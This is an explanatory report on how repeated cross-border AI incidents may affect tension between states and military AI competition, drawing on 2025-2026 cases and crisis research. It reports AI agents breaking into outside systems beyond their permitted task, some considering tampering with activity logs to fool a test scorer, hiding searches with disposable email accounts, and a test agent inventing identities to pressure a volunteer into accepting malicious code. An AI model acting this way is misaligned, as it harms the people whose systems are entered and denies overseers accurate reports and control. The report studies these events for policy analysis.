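# How repeated AI incidents affect tension between states and military AI competition

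## What an AI incident between states is

Artificial-intelligence (AI) systems now act across borders, and when one does damage in another country, the government there has to work out why. Suppose a ministry finds that an AI system from a rival state has entered its networks or fired on its forces, and that this is the third such case in a year. The rival blames a malfunction each time. Officials could accept that explanation, or they could decide that the rival is disguising attacks as accidents or has lost control of systems that may do more damage next time. The same evidence might fit any of these explanations, but a malfunction calls for a very different response from an attack.

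In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline could help. But he finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) got into sensitive infrastructure. The investor Stephen Wu asks in the same article whether the agreement's text defines an "incident". A stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash might all qualify.

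### Incidents and series of incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, unintended behaviour or misuse causes harm or comes close to causing it. Some definitions exclude near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits the term to events that injure people, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate rights, or harm property, communities or the environment. It calls events that are only potentially harmful "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, does count near harms, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

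The wider reading makes more sense for relations between states. A foreign AI agent that reads a defence ministry's files without damaging anything will alarm the ministry, even though it may have done little that appears on the OECD's list. The list also has no entry for harm to relations between two governments.

A cross-border incident is an AI incident whose effects fall on another state's government, forces, territory or networks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on legal liability, attributes such spillovers to cross-border data flows, shared infrastructure and transnational supply chains, which expose even well-governed states to failures that began elsewhere. Harm in many countries does not by itself make an incident cross-border in this sense. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built and tested criteria for deciding when an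 AI incident needs an international response, and they count an incident as cross-border if containing the harm requires international coordination. Psychological harm among chatbot users would always meet that criterion because the users live all over the world, but it gives no defence ministry a reason to suspect another state.

Whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators group incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set time window, and that assessors judge the severity of the whole group. This rule, which they took from European financial regulation, catches harms that look minor one at a time.

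Governments watching a rival are likely to group incidents differently than engineers would. If three unrelated software faults cause three intrusions, an engineer would record them separately because they share no root cause, but officials in the affected state may group them because they came from the same rival. An incident series is several incidents close enough in time and kind that a government interprets each in light of the earlier ones. Two governments can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a series exists.

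### Deliberate or unintended, military or civilian

AI incidents between states can mostly be classified by whether somebody intended the harm and whether the system was military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines a military system as one that a state's military institutions developed, operated or used.

- **Deliberate and military.** The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, funded influence operations that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles and spread them through sites posing as real news outlets. This is one of the ten cases on which Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria.
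- **Deliberate and civilian.** GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group with links to China, used Claude Code, a commercial programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. This case is also in Gomez and colleagues' set.
- **Unintended and civilian.** OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, among them an Australian government data portal, as The Straits Times reports.
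- **Unintended and military.** The clearest example is older than modern AI. In July 1988 a US warship mistook an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a military aircraft and shot it down. An automated identification system could make the same mistake.

An incident's category can change as investigators learn more. If they found that GTG-1002 worked for China's armed forces, the case would move from civilian to military, even though what happened on the victims' networks would be the same. Intent is even harder to classify. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, separates unintended safety failures from malicious attacks that derail how an AI system learns or acts, but a sabotaged system and a badly built one can misfire in the same way. Fujimoto and Benz describe a form of deterrence proposed by some strategists, called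 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. If governments adopted it, every accidental malfunction in a military laboratory would look like a possible attack.

Civilian incident reporting will not settle these questions, because its designers built it to contain harm. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria on the grounds that responders can rarely determine it early and do not need it to decide on coordination. (International rules on disease outbreaks likewise require countries to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.) Their scheme also follows existing legal exemptions for military systems, so it classifies the reported Israeli use of the AI targeting systems Lavender and Gospel as "discard". Both choices are sensible for containing harm. But a government that fears an attack will most want to know about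 intent and will care most about incidents that involve armed forces, so records that omit both are of little use for understanding tension between states.

### Crisis, rivalry and unplanned escalation

Political scientists use "crisis" more strictly than newspapers do. The standard dataset, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), includes an event only if a state's top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of involvement in fighting.

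Many serious incidents fall short of a crisis. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) collects 86 cases between 1918 and 2015 in which leaders felt threatened and pressed for time but did not think fighting had become more likely, and which never grew into crises. They include Iran Air 655 and the Soviet shooting-down of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and a Korean airliner in 1983. On this coding, even the killing of an airliner's passengers by a rival's armed forces did not lead the governments concerned to expect fighting. However, the dataset cannot show how likely an incident is to become a crisis, because it leaves out incidents that never became even near crises. It also ends before any of the AI cases relevant here, so it can show only that an incident need not become a crisis.

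A rivalry is a lasting relationship in which two states regard each other as threatening competitors. It affects how a state interprets an incident. Australia could treat the intrusion by OpenAI's agents as a lapse by an ally. The same intrusion into a Chinese portal would have occurred within a broad strategic rivalry that has AI competition at its core, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes it.

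Rivals also face a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, even if no state wants a war. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, says it wants AI to improve decision-making. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, relays a New York Times report that Chinese military researchers fear American AI could make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy, weakening China's ability to answer a first strike. They also worry that faster American decisions would leave rivals less time to react. The Times report draws on a review of more than 100 Chinese studies and on interviews with experts and former American officials. Chinese military institutes are also studying whether AI could help protect their own nuclear forces, which American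 planners may well find threatening in turn.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because one side's action crossed a line it did not know of or did not mean to cross. An example would be an AI agent straying into a network that the other side uses for nuclear warning. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) argues that escalation reinforces itself whether the trigger was accidental, inadvertent or deliberate, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself, even if the original stakes were low.

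### What military AI covers today

Much military AI is software that helps people find things. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme from 2017 that uses neural networks to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data. Ukraine has used MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence for long-range strikes. Israel uses Lavender and Gospel for similar work with satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage.

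Drones are the more visible military use of AI. They include uncrewed boats, aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones, and swarms that share data and adjust to threats as they go. AI is also used in cyber operations, and the GTG-1002 case suggests that a commercial coding tool is enough to make them faster. Decision support has the widest reach. The US strategy for joint command and control, as Fujimoto and Benz describe it, relies on AI to sort and analyse incoming information at increasing speed, and it also aims to bring nuclear command and communications into the same plan.

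Companies that supply AI to governments often sell it to other customers too. OpenAI works for the Pentagon under contracts that rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chinese law requires domestic companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, according to Mishra and colleagues. So a government that traces an intrusion to a private firm in a rival country has some reason to doubt that the matter is purely private.

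### Three claims that often run together

Warnings about AI and war tend to move quickly from accidents to arms programmes to fighting. These are three separate claims, and each can be true even if the next is false.

*Incidents raise suspicion.* Puscas argues that malfunctions in AI systems can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states. That is plausible, but a government may conclude that its rival is hostile or merely that its rival is careless, and a prompt and full explanation might even reassure it somewhat. Carelessness is also alarming, but it is a reason for technical safeguards more than for rearmament.

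*Suspicion speeds up military AI programmes.* Fujimoto and Benz see military AI creating pressures like those that drove nuclear build-ups, including the security dilemma, though whether "arms race" is the right name for the result is disputed. Other factors also drive these programmes. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, before the incidents of 2026. A budget increase after an incident is therefore little evidence that suspicion caused it, unless spending grows faster than it did before. Suspicion can also push governments towards talks, and the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is some evidence of this.

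*Faster programmes make war more likely.* Fujimoto and Benz argue that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI create new routes to escalation. Mishra and colleagues also worry that heavy reliance on AI could cause unintended engagements and leave diplomats less time, but they expect it to make targeting more accurate and misidentification rarer, which would remove some occasions for conflict. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing systems can already speed up escalation and flood leaders with information in a crisis. If they are right, part of the risk of war does not depend on incidents or on the pace of new programmes, and slowing those programmes would not remove it.

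These are arguments, mostly from position papers and risk taxonomies, and none of them measures how strong a link is. Their combined weight is also easy to overrate, because a sequence of three likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. To illustrate with made-up figures, if the first claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and each later claim has a 60 per cent chance if the one before it holds, the whole sequence has about a 22 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

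### The chain from incident to arms programme

The full sequence begins with an incident. The affected government then makes an attribution, meaning a judgement of who caused it and whether they meant to. That judgement may change what the government believes about its rival. Its allies either support it or urge calm. Military planners may then get more money, looser rules or earlier deployment dates, though they may equally be ordered to test more. If they field more systems in more places, they create more opportunities for another incident, which would start the sequence again.

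Governments can try to break the chain with confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and prior notice, which lower the risk that rivals misread each other. War on the Rocks stresses that such measures are voluntary and would not restrain either side's AI development. If they have any effect, it comes early in the chain, when officials decide what an incident was.

There is little direct evidence about AI for nearly every step between an incident and its effects on tension or military competition. Most of what scholars know comes from statistics on recurring crises, histories of particular rivalries and experiments, nearly all of it about incidents with people at the controls. Investigators of those incidents could usually identify a pilot or commander and trace their orders. An AI agent may do something no one ordered, and many copies of it can repeat the mistake before anyone notices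 the first.

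## The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and how governments reacted

From November 2025 onwards, companies and governments disclosed a series of cases in which AI systems had broken into other people's computers or tried to. In some cases, people had directed the AI at a target. In others, an AI agent had strayed from the work its developer gave it, and officials blamed the company that built it. Accusations against states, or against groups with ties to a country, came only in cases where people had directed the AI.

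| Made public | Affected | Who disclosed it | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | About 30 organisations in several countries | Anthropic | A Chinese state-sponsored group |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face, an American AI platform | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 23 September 2026 | An Australian health statistics portal | Australia's prime minister | OpenAI |
| 25 September and 1 October 2026 | US and Canadian government websites | OpenAI, then outside researchers | OpenAI and perhaps Google |
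| 11 November 2026 | Government bodies in Tajikistan | CloudSek, a security company | A group linked to Kazakhstan |
| 16 November 2026 | French websites | Google | Russian-speaking hackers |

### A spying campaign and a denial

Anthropic detected GTG-1002's espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The AI sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, so the operators had to check them.

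Anthropic could see all this because the group used accounts on its service. It is harder for outsiders to judge who the group was. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name their targets, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues known attackers, is more cautious and lists the group as having a "likely China nexus".

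The Chinese government responded within a day. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with Anthropic's report, objected to accusations made without evidence and said that China opposed hacking. China would probably have issued a denial whether or not it had ordered the campaign, so the denial is weak evidence either way. Anthropic made the denial easy by accusing China publicly while keeping most of its evidence private. According to The Star, the company had already said in August 2025 that Chinese hackers used its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. A government already inclined to distrust China could see the two incidents as the start of a series.

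### Alarm over Mythos, and a quarrel about copying

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company restricted access to it. Governments reacted to what the model could do, not to anything it had done, so its announcement was not an AI incident under the definition used here. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI before President Trump's state visit to China. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue earlier talks with China but found little interest. He said this had changed within a few weeks.

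The same article gives reasons to doubt that the change went deep. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they considered AI a race only one side could win. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Mythos could therefore make both governments more willing to talk while also making Chinese developers aware of how far behind they were.

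The US and China also disputed distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. This is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. In the month Mythos appeared, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba and judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

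China's foreign ministry said the accusations were unfounded and called for more cooperation. The commerce ministry took a harder line. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson said distillation was a normal practice that American companies also used, and threatened firm countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The spokesperson still offered talks between the governments.

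Between April and September, the US government went from leaving Beijing out of its accusation to suggesting that Beijing probably knew. New intelligence might explain the change, or bargaining before the leaders' meeting planned for later in September. Neither account ties the change to the summer's agent incidents. It shows that an accusation against private companies can become one against their government in five months, without anyone claiming that the government gave an order.

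### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced in mid-July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into it. For several days, the public knew that software had carried out the attack from start to finish but did not know who had built or launched the agents. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that they were its own and had escaped from an internal security test, as ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

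OpenAI took about a week to notice the intrusion, according to a Reuters report relayed in ITHome's *已证实首例：澳大利亚政府网站遭 OpenAI 智能体入侵*. On 26 August it published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. OpenAI's researchers had given about 1,200 agents a test of hacking skill, and nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face without any person telling them to. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents had considered tampering with records of their activity, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. AND Magazine's commentary *Part 2* adds that the investigators thought the deception was aimed at the program scoring the test, not at people. A victim would find it hard to tell this from its own logs, because altered records look much the same whatever the purpose.

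These facts are among the best established in this series because the developer admitted responsibility and outsiders examined the evidence. The legal consequences are still in dispute. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, accusing it of poor security and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the whole industry faces the same problem, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (Pravda.ru, 2026). *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of missing warnings before the July attack.

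### The Australian portal

The Australian breach came before the one at Hugging Face but became public two months later. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, after being denied certain data there. It retrieved some non-public files, and Australian authorities did not notice the breach.

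Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at its address for public tip-offs. Staff found the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Meanwhile, some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

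Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained about the late notice (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). He also raised the breach in a UN speech (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). OpenAI said that its models had taken actions the company did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

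Albanese blamed a company and did not claim that anyone had meant to attack Australia. *OpenAI代理入侵澳洲政府網站 阿爾巴尼斯批：事隔3個月才被通知*, by 韓學敏, reports that he expected legal consequences but would not say whether he had raised the breach with Trump at their meeting the evening before. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared to be normal. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the affair strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its first findings sooner (索炎琦, 2026, *外媒：OpenAI就其智能体擅自访问澳大利亚政府网站致歉*).

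Australia was already at odds with American technology companies and the US government over its ban on social media for children under 16. But it responded much as one would expect after an industrial accident caused by a foreign firm.

### American and Canadian websites, and other developers

Two days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its advanced models might also have gone after US government websites. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents could intrude on government systems without anyone intending it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

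Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reports that on 1 October researchers described failed attempts to hack American and Canadian government sites. The evidence pointed to agents from Google and OpenAI, but the researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible. Outside experts could identify only a probable source, even though the countries were friendly and no state was under suspicion.

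The security company Asymmetric Security published its own analysis of OpenAI's agents on the same day. According to the analysis, the agents accessed sites of the Australian government and other public bodies without authorisation between March and September 2026. They had opened private accounts that hid their searches and created temporary email addresses, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. Lianhe Zaobao's *OpenAI代理入侵澳洲政府網站 調查：試圖掩蓋活動軌跡* reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate. OpenAI replied that most of the activity reviewed so far was routine research, and that its models often visit government sites because they treat them as authoritative.

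According to the same article, the Trump administration still opposed binding rules that might slow American companies in their competition with China. On 29 September, Trump and several technology executives instead signed a voluntary accord on internal monitoring and independent audits.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to ITHome. Anthropic's cases are the best documented. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July 2026 that the company's models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests.

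In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. It ran agents through security tasks 122 times and found behaviour outside the permitted limits in ten of the runs, mostly from an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a real software project. The institute stopped the test and found no harm to real users, according to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*. The agent was American, but a British government body was running it. If the project's maintainers had worked for a rival state's ministry, that state could accurately have attributed the episode to a British government agency.

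### How Chinese and Russian officials responded

None of the incidents with stray agents had a known Chinese or Russian victim. Comments by officials in both countries therefore show how they viewed a rival's accident that had not harmed them.

Chinese state media used the Hugging Face case mainly to promote Chinese technology. Leading American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times on 23 July, concluded from the case that the world needed openness and cooperation. The article overstated the model's role. GLM-5.2 seems mostly to have helped investigators after the attack, as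 ChinaTalk explains, and a close reader of both investigations found no evidence that open models had provided much defence during it.

The tone varied between outlets. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo spread the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". The science ministry's newspaper published a neutral, technical report that drew on both investigations and proposed no policy. It interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, who recommended using AI to defend against AI and treating every agent as a possible insider threat. Global Times reported the Australian breach as a company's failure to notify the authorities. It quoted a Chinese robotics expert who wanted firms to immediately tell the local regulator about any abnormal access to a government site, even if the access did no damage.

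In this coverage, Chinese commentators treated OpenAI as careless and did not claim that the US government had sent the agents. OpenAI, METR and Redwood had made that reading easier by publishing their reports in Chinese as well as English. The coverage is limited evidence of what Beijing believes, because state media write for the public and the Global Times article on Australia appeared around the time of a summit with AI on the agenda. Chinese security agencies may have privately reached less generous conclusions.

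Russian officials gave the incidents less weight. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, thought AI was quite likely to cause harm and that states should try to agree on principles for its use, but he expected corporate greed to prevent an agreement, RT reported in September. On 9 October, after the Hugging Face and Australian cases had become public, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that nothing truly terrible or irreparable had happened so far, according to Moscow 24.

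An earlier Russian statement is more worrying. In May 2026, before any of these incidents became known, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said that the biggest AI developers were working as contractors for military and intelligence services, helping them plan operations and choose targets. He said these companies put other countries at risk while serving the interests of the state where they are registered, according to Kommersant. In June, Zakharova called for Russia to assess the risks of foreign AI companies that operate across borders, Interfax reports. Australia's calm response depended on distinguishing the company from the state, and an official who shares Alimov's view would be unlikely to accept that distinction.

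### Later cases with people behind them

In November, two security findings brought attention back to deliberate attacks. CloudSek said a hacking group linked to Kazakhstan had used an AI agent to take more than 2,000 documents from government bodies in Tajikistan (Kurir, citing Reuters). The reported link does not establish whether the Kazakh state was involved. The group ran the agent on free, openly available software, so a state or gang with modest resources could probably do the same.

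On 16 November Google announced what it said was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. Hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites with agents that found and exploited weaknesses without human help. The agents' technical documentation was in Russian, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). In that account, Google describes the attackers as Russian-speaking but does not accuse the Russian state. This caution is sensible because people in many countries write Russian.

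The same article mentions attacks on supermarket refrigeration equipment that were partly blamed on Iran, but it does not say that AI played any role. That month, American officials also had to deny that a foreign government had caused a series of outages in the United States, according to AND Magazine. On this evidence, neither episode counts as an AI incident. But both were in the news alongside the AI cases, and officials explaining the next unexpected failure would probably have had all of them in mind.

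All the cases in this account happened on computer networks, and none involved a weapon that misfired. This does not show that military AI worked well in these two years, because military failures can be easier to hide. OpenAI faced regulators, customers and a victim that had already spoken publicly, whereas an armed force can often classify the evidence when its targeting software fails. If people die, outsiders may not be able to tell whether software or a commander made the mistake.

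### What incidents among allies reveal about rivals

A sceptic could argue that most of this has no bearing on hostile states. The known victims of stray agents were in the United States, where the developers are based, or in countries allied with it. Australia had good reason to accept OpenAI's explanation, so its restraint is weak evidence of what China would have done in the same position.

There is no known case of a government responding to a stray agent from a rival country, which is the situation that matters most for tension between states. But the lack of public cases is poor evidence that none happened. Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI told it, and OpenAI would have had stronger reasons to hesitate before sending the same email to a Chinese ministry. If, hypothetically, stray agents entered ten systems in allied countries and ten in rival ones, and developers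 disclosed eight of the allied intrusions but only two of the rival ones, four-fifths of the known victims would be in allied countries even though the agents had entered both groups equally often. Rival governments that discovered an intrusion themselves might also keep it secret to avoid revealing how they found it.

OpenAI's explanation also suggests that similar incidents could affect rival states. If its models go to government sites because they treat those sites as authoritative, a question about Chinese health spending could lead an agent to a Chinese portal as readily as a question about Australia led one to Medicare. Language and the mix of questions that developers use in tests may make this less common, but Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an agent in either country would likely trigger use of the planned US-China incident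 channel.

If the victim of the Medicare breach had been China, investigators in Beijing would have found an American company's software in a government system, some non-public files taken, and a small test file left on the server. In related cases they would have found hidden searches and disposable email addresses. They would have waited 83 days for an explanation. All of that is consistent with espionage, and the company has contracts with the Pentagon. The Australian case is therefore a poor guide to how angry a rival would be, but it shows what evidence a rival would have and how long it might have to rely on that evidence alone.

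The deliberate incidents are a more direct guide because some of them occurred between rival states. In the GTG-1002 case, an American company accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of espionage, Beijing denied it, and the public could not tell who was right. But because the espionage was real, the dispute doesn't show whether a state that truthfully blamed a malfunction would be believed more readily.

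### Why the count of incidents cannot show the rate

It would help to know whether AI incidents are becoming more frequent. Public archives such as the AI Incident Database cannot answer this by themselves, because they depend largely on press reports. The number of entries is roughly a product of several things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed × share reported in the press

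An incident archive can grow faster even when incidents are no more frequent. In a hypothetical year with 100 incidents, developers or victims detect 50 per cent, they disclose 20 per cent of those, and the press covers 50 per cent of what they disclose, so the archive gains 5 entries (100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). If a scandal then makes everyone more alert, and detection rises to 80 per cent, disclosure to 50 per cent and coverage to 100 per cent, another 100 incidents the next year would add 40 entries, eight times as many.

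In 2026, OpenAI found the older Medicare breach because the Hugging Face affair had prompted it to review past behaviour across "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Reuters, as relayed by ITHome, found that OpenAI had sometimes reported incidents late because it noticed them late, and had sometimes chosen not to disclose malicious activity at all. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which the state says is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. If that is true, much of the record was missing, and an archive that added those cases now would show a jump caused by the litigation rather than by a rise in incidents.

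Incident counts also depend on how an archive assigns dates and what it treats as a single incident. The Medicare breach falls in June if sorted by when it happened and in September if sorted by when it was published. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as nearly 700. The total can also rise while each agent becomes safer, if companies run many more agents.

A controlled test avoids some of these problems because the total number of runs is known. The UK institute's ten runs out of 122 come to about 8 per cent. Testers could see whether that share was rising by repeating the same tasks under the same conditions with each new generation of models. However, the figure does not describe ordinary use, because the institute had adjusted internet access and some safeguards for its research.

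Relations between states may depend more on when incidents are disclosed than on how often they occur, because governments can react only to what they know. The activity that Asymmetric traced was spread over about seven months, but the public learned of the Australian, American and Canadian cases within nine days, from 23 September to 1 October. To observers abroad, this would have looked like a sudden wave of faults.

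## Whether one crisis makes the next more likely

A run of AI incidents is most dangerous if each one makes the next more likely or more serious. The nearest statistical evidence comes from older crises, but for a long time researchers did not ask whether one crisis affected the next. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson (2008) point out in *Serial crisis behavior and escalating risks* that most statistical work treated the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as independent cases, even though the same two governments confronted each other in both.

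### Three views of repeated crises

Leng (1983) argued in *When Will They Ever Learn?* that repeated crises lead towards war, because a government that fared badly in one crisis enters the next determined to look tougher. John Vasquez gives a similar account in *The War Puzzle* (1993) and adds that hardliners gain influence with each crisis.

Charles McClelland was more hopeful, suggesting in *The Acute International Crisis* (1961) that governments learn to cope with repeated crises as officials get to know what their opponent usually does and emergencies become more routine. The Cold War offered some support for this at the time, since the crises over Berlin, Korea, Suez and Quemoy (an island near the Chinese coast) had passed without a general war between the superpowers.

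Erik Gartzke and Michael Simon, in *Hot Hand* (1999), doubted that crises affect one another. The title comes from basketball, where fans believe a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again, even if the run is only luck. Two states that disagree about a border will probably have several crises over it because the disagreement outlasts each one, and some of them will fall close together by chance.

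The basketball example is less clear-cut than it first seemed. Researchers had checked how often players scored after a run of successful shots, but in short sequences this method is biased against finding real streaks. For example, with three tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads among tosses that follow a head averages 5/12, not 1/2, across the sequences that contain such a toss. The point about lasting quarrels does not depend on the basketball result.

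A lasting quarrel between two states can make it look as if one crisis causes the next. Suppose that 10 of 100 dyads (pairs of states) have such a quarrel and a 20 per cent chance of a crisis each year, while the other 90 have a 1 per cent chance. Suppose also that no crisis affects later ones. In the first year, about two of the quarrelling dyads and one of the others will have a crisis. In the second year, the dyads that had a crisis have about a 14 per cent chance of another, against 2.6 per cent for the rest. A researcher who did not know which dyads had the quarrel would wrongly conclude that one crisis makes another more than five times as likely.

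The disagreement matters to a government deciding how hard to try to contain an incident. Preventing a crisis avoids the harm it would have caused. If Leng is right, it also makes later crises less dangerous, but if Gartzke and Simon are right, the dispute will keep leading to crises at the same rate.

### Leng's six pairs

Leng studied 18 crises, three in a row between each of six pairs of states with roughly equal military strength. He used a record of each side's actions to judge how coercively it had bargained. He expected policymakers to judge a strategy by how the last crisis ended and to explain the result in terms of power and resolve. A government that had succeeded would repeat its strategy, while one that had failed would decide that it had not seemed strong enough and would rely more on threats and shows of force.

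Leng found a significant shift towards coercion after unsuccessful crises. His rule of thumb was that evenly matched rivals are likely to be at war by their third crisis. For example, a state that backs down in the first crisis might open the second with harsher threats, while its rival repeats the firmness that worked before. By the third, neither government could easily retreat without seeming to have learned nothing. Leng (1988) later built four game-theory models in *Crisis Learning Games* to explain why answering failure with more coercion tends to have results that nobody wanted.

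The evidence is thin, however. Each pair had three crises, which gives only two comparisons between one crisis and the next, or 12 in the whole sample. Leng also chose only pairs that had already had three crises, which excluded those that settled their differences after the first. The sample can therefore show how bargaining changes when crises recur, but not how often they recur.

McClelland and Leng both assume that governments learn from crises but disagree about the lesson. *Learning and the Evolution of Enduring International Rivalries* (1999) concludes that learning does not necessarily promote peace and that misperception does not necessarily prolong a conflict. Experience can also make officials too relaxed. *Crisis and Threat in the International Setting* (McClelland 1975) gives the example of Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, who at first responded calmly to the crisis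 of 1914 because he expected it to end like the Bosnian crisis of 1908. An official who had seen three AI malfunctions come to nothing could make the same mistake if the fourth incident were an attack.

### Colaresi and Thompson's test

Michael Colaresi and William Thompson tested the rival views on a much larger scale in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002). Their data cover about 145 crises from 1918 to 1995. Each observation is a dyad-year, meaning one pair of states in one year.

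They used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers also use to compare how long patients survive. Each time a war breaks out, the model compares the dyad that went to war with all the dyads that could have gone to war at that moment but did not. If the dyads that fight tend to have more crises behind them, the model attaches a higher risk to past crises. In simplified form:

risk of war = baseline risk at that time × multiplier for past crises × multipliers for the controls

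The baseline can vary over time in any way, so the researchers did not have to assume a pattern for it. The controls are other characteristics of the two states that might explain both their crises and their wars. Without them, the estimated effect of past crises would include any risk that came from those characteristics.

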